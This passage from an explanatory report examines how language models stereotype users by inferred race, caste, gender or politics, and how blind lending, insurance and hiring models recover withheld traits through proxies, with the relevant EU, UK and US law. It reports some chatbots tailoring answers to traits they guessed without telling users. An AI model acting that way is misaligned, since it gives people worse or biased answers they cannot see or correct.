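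| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Running the formula backwards shows that about 70% of the open models' guesses fitted the stereotype. GPT-5 mini also guessed far too often, but fewer than 60% of its guesses fitted the stereotype. A model with no lean would score 50%. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as owning a blue pen, the open models went back to answering "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the cues caused the guessing.

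Among the open models, bias was highest for caste (0.60) and social class (0.43) and lowest for gender, the trait that fairness researchers have studied most. The class figure may be inflated, because one of the cues for poverty is being homeless, which comes close to stating it. Some guesses rest on real differences between groups. Older people have more memory problems on average, for example, but it is a mistake to treat that average as a fact about Person A.

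### When the answer should differ

A good doctor would not ignore such averages altogether. Lower abdominal pain in anyone who could be pregnant can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency. A chatbot that gave everyone the same advice about this pain would serve some people badly.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected cases where the right answer depends on a person's group. A model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of the 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed. Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions, and group affects the right answer in only half of them. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jews.

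Each model gets two scores. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where one group is the correct answer and 1,000 where the groups should be treated the same. It picks the correct group on 600 of the first kind and wrongly treats the groups differently on 200 of the second. Its *difference awareness* is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. Its *contextual awareness* is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. Always treating groups differently would raise the first score and lower the second.

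Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on two popular fairness tests but rarely got above 0.75 on either of this benchmark's measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually made their difference awareness worse. After that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was. The benchmark leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently, so there is still no test of this kind for the case where adaptation matters most.

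Whether adapting to a trait is useful or wrongful depends partly on whether the trait changes the right answer. Pregnancy, for example, changes what abdominal pain can mean. But a doctor had confirmed that identity did not change the right answer for the symptoms in Kearney and colleagues' questions, so a difference in the answers between groups is an error.

A guessed trait's relevance to a question does not by itself justify changing the answer, and a change that works against the person needs a much better justification than accuracy. If employers in some trade pay women less, a model that bases its advice on accurate predictions of offers would tell a woman to ask for less, which would help keep the gap open. Wang, Phan and colleagues separate questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be, and "What salary should I ask for?" is at least partly the second kind.

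It also matters whether the user stated the trait or the model guessed it. Someone who writes that she is twelve weeks pregnant wants the model to take that into account. A guess is often wrong. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama 3.3 recognised only half of the women as women from their messages. A chatbot that silently fitted its medical advice to such guesses would give the other half advice meant for men, and they could not correct the mistake because they would not know the chatbot had made it.

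In most medical cases, it is better to ask or to cover both possibilities, as in "If you could be pregnant, go to hospital now." The user then has to answer a question or read an extra sentence. Asking also carries a less obvious risk. Haq and Saldías found that openly stating a Black identity led to more refusals, so inviting people to state their traits is safe only if the model then treats them properly.

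Political tailoring is harder to judge because a question like "How can we improve the world?" has no single right answer, and a conservative may well prefer a conservative reply. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* cites earlier research in which tailoring replies to a user's group made them more helpful. The objection to ChatGPT's tailoring is that users didn't ask for it and weren't told about it. A user's politics should not affect the answers to factual questions, like the ones Kearney and colleagues asked about climate and gun control.

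Models can also fail by barely using a trait they can detect. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tests models that listen to speech. They could usually tell a speaker's gender from the voice, but their replies were much like the ones they gave with no information about the speaker. Once the prompt stated the gender, they adapted their replies sharply. They did worse with age, as hearing a voice pushed their replies towards those suited to a child, whatever the speaker's age.

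### Newer and larger models

Making models larger does not fix these problems, but current evidence does not show that it always makes them worse. Hidden dialect prejudice grew with size in the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, the newest of which was GPT-4. In ImplicitBBQ, bias showed no clear trend with size among open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had the highest bias score, at 0.39, and Mistral's 7-billion model had the lowest, at 0.23. The contrast between GPT-5 and Grok 4 in the guessing audit suggests that a developer's training choices matter more than size.

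Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. The more capable ones were better at limiting different treatment to questions that called for it, but no better at recognising real differences.

The closed models in ImplicitBBQ did much better than the open ones, which is the best sign of progress so far. But the closed models were small, cheap versions, and the researchers tested each on only 600 questions. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments on dialect or real conversations included a company's flagship closed model. One reason is that the usual methods need the probability of each possible next word. Hofmann and colleagues already had to change some of their experiments because OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4's probabilities. Outsiders can still ask the same question hundreds of times and count the answers, but that costs more.

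A model can refuse to guess a trait, as GPT-5 did, and still use it in its answers. Researchers also know little about how months of tailored answers affect people. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalised models over time, but it tailored replies only to traits that users had stated, and it lists the effect of inferred traits as an open question.

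## Why leaving the trait out does not keep it out

The simplest way to stop a model from treating people differently because of a protected trait is to withhold the trait. A lender can leave race off its application form, and an insurer can leave sex out of its pricing data. The resulting "blind" model is not given the trait, but it may reconstruct it from the other inputs, and its predictions can be close to those of a model that is given it. How close depends on how well the other inputs identify the trait and how much the trait would add to the prediction.

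### What a blind model predicts

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files. Eighty belong to group B, where 20% of people with such files default, and twenty belong to group A, where 10% do. A model given each applicant's group would predict 20% for group B and 10% for group A. A model without that information has to give all 100 the same score. The most accurate score is 18%, because 16 applicants from group B and 2 from group A will default.

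Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, state the general rule. Write *m*(*x*, *t*) for the best prediction about a person with inputs *x* and trait *t*, and P(*t* | *x*) for the probability that someone with those inputs has that trait. The best blind prediction is

*m*(*x*) = the sum, over all values of *t*, of *m*(*x*, *t*) × P(*t* | *x*).

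This is the average of the group-specific predictions, weighted by the probability of each group. In the example it is 20% × 0.8 + 10% × 0.2. The weights amount to an attribute inference that nobody has to program. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out that this inference is implicit in the definition of a blind price. Any training method that rewards accurate predictions pushes a model towards *m*(*x*), and therefore towards those weights.

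The rule describes only the model's output, so a model could arrive at 18% without any internal quantity that a probe would detect as group membership. But when the inputs identify the group almost with certainty, one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so the blind model gives nearly the same score as a model given the trait.

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, with default rates of 10% and 20%, and the lender's model uses only which side of the city an applicant lives on. The address correctly indicates the group for a share *q* of the people in each group, and it is related to default only through group membership. An applicant whose address points to group B belongs to it with probability *q*, so the blind score (the default rate predicted without knowing the group) is 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 + 10*q* percent. An applicant whose address points to group A gets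 20 − 10*q* percent.

Members of group B get the higher score with probability *q* and the lower one otherwise. Their average is 20 − 20*q*(1 − *q*), and the average for group A is 10 + 20*q*(1 − *q*). The gap between the two averages, in percentage points, is

10 − 40*q*(1 − *q*) = 10(2*q* − 1)².

| Accuracy of the proxy (*q*) | Score if it points to A | Score if it points to B | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Gap in points |
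|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 16% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 18% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.5% | 19.5% | 10.95% | 19.05% | 8.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The square appears because a better proxy both moves the two scores further apart and gives more members of each group the score associated with that group. Both effects are proportional to 2*q* − 1, so a weak proxy does almost nothing, while a strong one restores most of the gap that leaving out the trait was meant to close. Even a strong proxy misclassifies people who resemble the other group. At 0.95, one in twenty members of group A gets a score of 19.5%, nearly twice the group's default rate.

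If the trait would add nothing to the prediction, the weights don't matter. Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which an insurer knows two things about each customer. One determines the customer's expected claims. The other has no effect on expected claims but has a correlation of 0.9 with a protected trait, so the insurer could guess the trait quite well. The best price is the same whether or not the insurer knows the trait, because the group-specific predictions are equal and their average is therefore the same whatever the weights.

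That observation also suggests a remedy, giving everyone the same weights whatever their inputs. Lindholm and colleagues call the result a discrimination-free price, and in the loan example it would be 15% for everyone. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), this price equals the blind price when the outcome does not depend on the trait once the inputs are known.

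### Deleting the obvious proxy

A lender could delete the address too. But suppose three other details remain in the file, each matching the applicant's group 80% of the time, and the three are independent within each group. Any one of them alone would produce a gap of 3.6 points. Together they would produce a gap of 6.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a 95% accurate address, so deleting the best proxy would remove less than a fifth of the gap.

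Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model denied the intuitive proxies for a trait that predicts its target will usually rely on less intuitive ones. If an insurer withheld genetic test results and family history, for instance, the model could use viewing habits, spending and location instead. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst attribute this to "redundant encodings", meaning that other data already contain information about who belongs to the group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model, trained on twenty years of loans with no record of skin colour, relies on postcodes.

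Combinations of inputs that can reveal a protected trait are hard to spot because no single input looks suspicious. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls them complex proxies. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which predicts much better whether they are an immigrant when combined with the country where they live. Checking inputs one at a time would understate how much they reveal together.

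Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure all the proxies in a dataset at once by training a classifier to predict the trait from everything else. Their results for eight pairings of a dataset with a trait included AUCs of 0.68 for ethnicity in employment data, 0.93 for sex in income data and 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays.

Nobody has settled how high such a figure must be before a dataset has a proxy problem. Practitioners often sort features into low, medium and high risk, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* finds no clear way to set thresholds that work across demographic groups. The figure also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates strongly with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole, and asks which correlation should count when employers across the state use the model.

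### Two cities with the same model

Writers on proxy discrimination agree that it includes redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods as a way of refusing Black customers. They disagree about models that nobody designed to discriminate. Two imaginary cities illustrate the disagreement. In both, address identifies a resident's group with 95% accuracy.

In Ashby, employers lay off members of group B first. Twenty per cent of group B and 10% of group A default, wherever they live. In Milton, one side of the city has lost its jobs. On that side 19.5% of borrowers default, and on the other side 10.5% do, whatever their group. Most of group B lives on the side without jobs, so about 19% of group B and 11% of group A default.

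Lending records that leave out the group look the same in both cities, and a blind model trained in either gives the same scores, 19.5% and 10.5%, with the same gap of 8.1 points between the groups. An auditor with only the model could not tell which city it came from. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a related result in formal logic, that a decision process contains no proxy without background knowledge that mentions the protected trait.

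Prince and Schwarcz count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because of its link with the group. The discrimination need not be intentional. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. The model is probably discriminating by proxy on genetics, because membership would stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each person's genetic risk. It is probably not doing so on race, even if Black customers pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well if the insurer knew everyone's race.

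The lender in Ashby therefore discriminates by proxy and the lender in Milton does not, which matches the formula for blind predictions. Once the address is known, knowing the group would change predicted risk only in Ashby. A lender can check for this by adding the trait back and refitting the model. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats a shift in the proxy's weight as direct evidence that the proxy was standing in for the trait. The weight on the address would fall to zero in Ashby and stay the same in Milton.

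This check needs data on the trait, which a blind lender may not have collected. It also works worst on the strongest proxies. Among 2,000 applicants with a 99% accurate address, only 20 live on the side that does not match their group, ten from each group. If the city is Ashby, the lender should expect two defaults among the ten from group B and one among the ten from group A. If it is Milton, the numbers swap. That difference is too small to tell the cities apart, and a perfect proxy would leave no mismatched applicants to compare. Tschantz adds that some fitting methods split the weight evenly between two inputs that predict equally well, so the test can make either one look like a proxy for the other.

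Prince and Schwarcz argue that laws against using predictive traits exist mainly to prevent bad outcomes for protected groups, and that how those outcomes come about is secondary. They would call Milton ordinary disparate impact, which falls outside their definition of proxy discrimination. But a member of group B faces the same outcome in Milton as in Ashby, so their reason for worrying about proxy discrimination applies to Milton too.

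Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search a program for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the trait and influences the output. The result must predict the trait, and the trait must predict the result. A full postcode may predict race, but race does not predict which of a hundred postcodes someone lives in. The yes-or-no result "this postcode is in a mainly Black area" meets both requirements, so that is the proxy. Without the two-way requirement, almost every model would appear to use a proxy, since a large enough set of inputs taken together predicts any trait.

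Their search can also find a proxy that the results do not reveal. In one of their examples, a bank favours White areas but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably refuse. Its offers then have no association with race, yet the program still contains a step that sorts people by race. The search would flag the address in both Ashby and Milton, because it does not test why the address predicts default. Datta and colleagues leave a person to decide whether a use is acceptable, for example because the business needs it. This keeps that judgement out of the technical method, but the method then cannot settle the question on which the two cities differ.

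Other definitions depend on whether the trait causes the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues, whose definitions Tschantz examines, count a feature as a proxy only if it lies downstream of the trait in a causal diagram and someone chooses to label it a proxy. Address qualifies in both cities if landlords determine where members of group B live by refusing to rent to them, but in neither if a family's country of origin determines both its address and its group membership. Tschantz objects that good proxies often share a cause with their target. For example, an employer that wants workers with low health costs could favour applicants willing to collect shopping trolleys, because good health produces both low costs and that willingness.

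The same definition counts indirect effects. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring model that gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. Changing someone's subject would change their experience, and so their score. The model could therefore count as discriminating through degree subject even though it barely uses it directly.

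**Elements and degrees.** Tschantz breaks the existing definitions into seven elements:

- *capacity*: the trait is predictable from the proxy;
- *use*: the proxy affects the score;
- *target unused*: the model does not use the trait itself;
- *bottom-line impact*: the scores end up associated with the trait;
- *consequential use*: using the proxy causes that association;
- *capacity-induced use*: the model uses the proxy because it predicts the trait;
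- *substitution*: the model uses the proxy because it lacks the trait.

Ashby has all seven elements, and Milton has the first five. Tschantz declines to set a cutoff and holds that the label "proxy" fits better the more elements are present and the stronger they are. Capacity alone is not enough to make something a proxy. A test for the sickle-cell gene is associated with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell disease.

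Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, wants to compare models by their total proxy power instead of classifying them. Total proxy power is the amount of variation in the outcome that the protected trait indirectly explains through the model's variables. In an invented example, a lender can predict repayment equally well with a credit-score model, whose proxy power for race is 0.08, or with a model based on details such as the applicant's device and email address, whose proxy power is 0.05. Fagan would have the lender use the second model. Fagan would also ban near-perfect substitutes for a trait when other variables can serve the same purpose, and suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap proxy power.

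The measurement is the weak point. One method Fagan proposes is to add race to the finished model and measure how much R² rises. In Ashby, adding the group raises R² by 1.9 percentage points if the address is 60% accurate, by 0.4 if it is 95% accurate and by nothing if it is perfect. The increase is smallest for the model that reproduces the group most accurately, because it reflects only what the proxy missed. Fagan warns that comparisons of R² can mislead, but this fault would persist even with perfect data. Fagan's more intuitive method multiplies each variable's correlation with the trait by its importance to the prediction. That figure rises with accuracy, but it is the same in Ashby and Milton.

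| Definition | Ashby (group drives default) | Milton (place drives default) |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No |
| Datta and colleagues | Yes, unless a judge excuses it | Yes, unless a judge excuses it |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | If group membership affects address | If group membership affects address |
| Tschantz | Seven elements of seven | Five of seven |
| Fagan | If an equally accurate model has less proxy power | If an equally accurate model has less proxy power |

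Only Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on whether the model has recovered the withheld trait, but it is the hardest to check without data on that trait. Checking Datta and colleagues' definition requires access to the program and a sample of people whose trait the auditor knows. Courts use their own tests, which do not exactly match any of these definitions.

### When a better model makes it worse

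Prince and Schwarcz predict that proxy discrimination will grow as models improve and datasets expand. Their prediction holds in Ashby. A more capable model extracts more information from the same file, so *q* rises towards the maximum the inputs allow, and the gap grows from a fraction of a point to most of the ten points.

But it climbs only because the trait predicts default. If both groups defaulted at 10%, the average would be 10% however well the model could tell them apart. Something close to this happened in the chest X-ray models that Kim and colleagues studied, where sex was the easiest trait to read but removing it barely changed the diagnoses.

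Prince and Schwarcz qualify their claim by distinguishing between the reasons a trait might predict an outcome. Sometimes the trait is itself the cause, as with the gene for Huntington's disease, and no other fact about a person can replace it. An insurer's model that lacks the test result will keep getting better at finding stand-ins, such as visits to a support group's website. In other cases the trait stands in for something that companies cannot yet measure well. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, so a model without data on sex will infer it from other data until devices that record braking can measure care directly.

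Sometimes a direct measure of what matters exists, but the model doesn't have it. If a job needs tall people and nobody has recorded the applicants' heights, a model might infer sex from viewing habits to help predict height. Once the model has the heights, that inference is no longer useful, so more data reduces this kind of proxy discrimination.

Giving a lender the information that the trait stands in for does not necessarily reduce the gap between groups. Suppose the groups default at different rates only because of unstable income. In either group, 25% of people with unstable incomes default, as do 5% of people with stable ones. Three-quarters of group B and one-quarter of group A have unstable incomes, which gives the familiar default rates of 20% and 10%. A lender that cannot see income stability gains by inferring the group from the address. A lender that can see it has no use for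 the group or the address, so the proxy discrimination stops, but the gap in average scores grows from 8.1 points to the full 10. As Weerts and colleagues note, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce an association between the trait and the outcome. The treatment of individuals does improve, since members of group B with stable incomes now get a score of 5%, where most of them used to get 19.5%.

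All of this assumes the records are right. Suppose instead that both groups really default at 10%, but the lender writes off late loans to group B sooner, so its records show 20% for that group. As the model gets better at inferring the group, the gap in scores grows exactly as before, from 0.4 points to 8.1 to 10, although the real gap is zero. The lender would also count each step as a gain in accuracy, because it measures accuracy against its own records.

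Ceccon and colleagues tested this on real datasets by changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a share of the disadvantaged group in the training data. They trained models on this data without the trait and tested them on clean data. Among people who really had the favourable outcome, they compared the share in each group that the model identified correctly.

| Outcome and trait | How well other inputs predict the trait (AUC) | Gap, clean labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
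|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| High income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| No reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Where the other inputs revealed the trait, the models learned to give lower scores to the group whose labels had been corrupted. Where they did not, the models could not separate the groups and gave both lower scores. The datasets differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies, so the comparison between rows is only suggestive. A further experiment is more convincing. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs most closely tied to sex from the income data, one at a time, the corrupted labels did less harm. The corruption was artificial, and changing every label is far harsher than anything a careless lender would do, but on the income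 data changing a fifth of them more than doubled the gap.

Biased labels also undercut a common argument for leaving proxies alone. Barocas and Selbst hold that the only way to avoid systematically disadvantaging protected groups is to make all decisions less accurate. But Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that dropping an input can improve predictions of the real outcome. Their example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests and given the neighbourhood will raise that person's score when it should lower it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would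 leave out any input that, after accounting for the other inputs, is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and the true outcome in the other. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the records lack.

Even with sound labels, removing a proxy may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. Fagan imagines an employer choosing 100 people with a model that uses degree subject, which is strongly linked to sex. The model picks 60 men and 40 women. Without degree subject, it picks 50 of each, and the predicted profit is still $20 million. The numbers are invented, and an employer would have to test whether the same holds for its own data.

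An auditor who watches one known proxy can also mistake a more capable model for a fairer one. Tschantz describes a trait that equals the product of two inputs, alongside a third input that is a noisy copy of the trait. A model that can only add up its inputs may rely on the noisy copy, while a model that can multiply doesn't need it because it can compute the trait exactly. Similarly, a lending model might give the postcode no weight because it has inferred the applicant's group more precisely from spending.

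Evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from American mortgages. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. There are two possible reasons. A flexible model can pick up patterns that a simple one misses, such as a risk that rises steeply only below a certain income, and those patterns may affect groups differently. It can also "triangulate" race from the other inputs. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers report that flexibility was the main source of the unequal effects. They also report that machine learning would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages but make interest rates more unequal among successful applicants.

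So in that market, most of the extra disparity came from better use of legitimate inputs, as in the example of unstable incomes, and a rule aimed only at hidden inference of race would have left most of it in place. Hidden inference could account for more of the disparity at a lender that uses years of card transactions, which probably contain many more clues to race than a mortgage application does.

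## How discrimination law treats a proxy

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job, half of them from women, and interviews the 200 applicants a model ranks highest. The model was trained on managers' ratings of earlier recruits and is not given any applicant's sex or ethnicity. It infers both, imperfectly, from career gaps, colleges, sports clubs and languages, and it gives lower scores to women and to members of one ethnic minority. Nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it. The company interviews 120 men and 80 women.

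A European court would need to decide whether a company's use of a proxy is direct or indirect discrimination. An employer can justify indirect discrimination, but it usually can't justify direct discrimination (age is the main exception). An American court would need to decide whether the company intended the result.

### When a proxy counts as the trait

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse "on grounds of" a protected characteristic in EU law, or "because of" one in UK law. An employer can do this without mentioning the characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch youth centre judged a woman the best candidate for a job but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her sick pay. The EU Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It made no difference that no men had applied,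 and she did not have to prove the employer was at fault.

The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination. UK courts now ask whether a criterion "exactly corresponds" to the trait, as Weerts and colleagues explain. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's rule fits this test because it disadvantaged only men, even though men over 65 swam free.

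The EU court has been less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban limited to large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also apply to a person wearing a large political badge, so it would probably not count as direct discrimination under the British test.

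*CHEZ* (2015) comes closer to the hiring model, because the proxy was a neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, saying that people there tampered with them. Elsewhere it put them at about eye level. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The court held that she could bring the claim, and that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It left that finding to the Bulgarian court, but listed facts that suggested such reasons, including the company's failure to produce evidence of the tampering. The district did not have to correspond exactly to an ethnic group, because the test was why the company had singled it out.

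Two years later, in *Jyske Finans*, the same court considered a Danish lender that asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. It found no direct discrimination, because a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

### Direct discrimination that nobody intended

Weerts and colleagues argue that a model can discriminate directly even if nobody meant it to. They require the model to contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the trait and has a significant influence on the score, even if it is not the main influence. If the model does, the employer generally has no defence, however well the model predicts.

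Two facts that each reveal little about an applicant's sex can reveal it in combination. For example, if a boys' school starts to admit girls, attendance there then reveals little about an applicant's sex, and neither does age. But a model that favours former pupils above a certain age is favouring men, because all the pupils were boys when they attended. A flexible model could find many such combinations without anyone noticing, and no court has yet decided how complicated a combination it would accept as a proxy.

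Statistics alone won't identify which proxies are inextricably linked to a protected trait. Weerts and colleagues looked for such links in a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was only 0.27. Yet nearly everyone recorded as a "husband" was male and nearly everyone recorded as a "wife" was female, so those entries are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. All 23 people from Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is a small sample, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would probably reject country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.

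One objection is that a learned guess is rarely exact. Suppose the hiring model's internal estimate of sex is right for 95% of applicants. Some men then get the lower score meant for women, so the estimate fails the British test. A decent answer is that UK law also protects people from treatment based on a trait they are wrongly thought to have, and *CHEZ* protected a woman who merely shared a district with Roma residents. A man who gets a lower score because the model classifies him as a woman might therefore have a claim of his own. But this answer assumes that the model uses an estimate of sex, and a model that only lowers scores for career gaps has not classified him as a woman.

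Another objection is that a company that never looked inside its model has no reasons about ethnicity for a court to examine. This makes *CHEZ* difficult to apply, since it depends on the company's reasons. Courts can also find direct discrimination when a manager's bias was unconscious. Weerts and colleagues do not rely on a comparison between such bias and a model's internal estimate of ethnicity, because judges have decided those cases by looking at a particular person's thinking and have set out no test that would transfer to software.

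The broadest objection is that the argument could treat indirect discrimination as direct. Almost any accurate model trained on an unequal society relies on something correlated with a protected trait, and a ban without a defence would outlaw most such models. Weerts and colleagues avoid this by requiring something close to a deterministic link, asking whether the applicant would have met the criterion but for her sex. That test covers pregnancy and the old school, but not a postcode that is merely common in one ethnic group. In the hiring example, a direct claim based on sports clubs and career gaps would therefore probably fail in Britain, unless an expert could show that the model combined them into an estimate of sex and that this estimate drove the scores.

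### Indirect discrimination and its defence

Indirect discrimination law covers a neutral criterion that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had lower pass rates in a test they needed for promotion, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. Applicants ranked by an opaque model can therefore rely on differences in its results without showing what the model inferred.

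The employer can then defend the model by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Choosing capable staff is a legitimate aim, so the argument will usually be about proportion, including whether the score predicts how well people do the job and whether another model would do so nearly as well with a smaller gap. Accuracy measured against managers' ratings is weak evidence if the managers were biased.

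Accurate prediction is no defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU court ruled out sex as a factor in insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. So an insurer or employer has a strong interest in having a court treat its use of a proxy as indirect discrimination.

### Intent and impact in the United States

American federal law covers similar ground but divides it differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main statute on discrimination at work, prohibits both disparate treatment, which usually requires intent, and disparate impact, which does not.

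It is hard to show that an employer used a proxy to discriminate intentionally. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension rights became secure. The Supreme Court held that dismissing someone over pension rights is not in itself age discrimination, since those rights depended on years of service. It left open whether an employer discriminates by age when it targets people with a certain pension status because they are likely to be old. A proxy therefore counts as disparate treatment when someone chooses it as a stand-in for the trait, which the company in the hiring example did not do. Knowing about the effect would not be enough either, as federal appeals judges in California have held that awareness of a policy's adverse consequences does not establish intent.

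Disparate impact fits the example much better. The model selected 24% of the men and 16% of the women. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and here the ratio is two-thirds. A model that ranked people without regard to sex would produce a gap at least this wide about once in 500 rounds of hiring. Once an applicant shows the gap and ties it to the model, the company must prove that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the company refused to adopt an effective alternative with less impact. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where a reasonable factor other than age is enough.

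### What the admissions ruling changed

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-based admissions at two universities. It still allowed universities to consider what an applicant had learned from experiences connected with race, but warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

Fagan reads that warning as a rule about purpose. In one of Fagan's examples, an admissions committee notices that high test scores combined with many hours of volunteering are common among East Asian applicants, and unlawfully marks down the combination to admit fewer of them. Another committee could mark down the same combination for an unrelated reason without breaking the rule. Telling the two committees apart depends on evidence, and Fagan doubts that a decision-maker can innocently use a variable that tracks race closely and has little other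 use.

The ruling does little for an applicant whom a model disadvantages by accident. It also concerned universities, and a different statute covers employers. It may matter more to an employer that tries to correct its model. An employer that adjusts scores so that more women and minority applicants get interviews is acting because of sex and race, and the scholars Fagan surveys disagree about whether such adjustments are discriminatory. Race-neutral changes are legally safer for now. After a Virginia high school began reserving places for the best pupils at each middle school, the share of its offers going to Asian American students fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

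### Federal agencies withdraw

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop or cut back their use of disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since given disparate-impact cases low priority, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). The EEOC has also taken down its 2023 guidance, which told employers they could be liable for the disparate impact of AI hiring tools. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute.

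The EEOC's retreat removes a potential enforcer in AI hiring more than an active one. Even before the order, the agency had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Its main contribution was a brief supporting a private plaintiff.

The change goes further in lending. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had contained an "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because of its results. The final rule, posted on April 21, 2026 and effective that July, removes the test. In its summary of the rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau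 says that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

In another of Fagan's examples, a bank may not refuse a loan because of marital status, but its model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both variables predict default only because they stand in for divorce. Under the effects test, the bank's liability depended on whether it could predict default equally well with variables less closely tied to marital status. Without the test, a divorced applicant has to show that the bank chose the variables to target divorced people.

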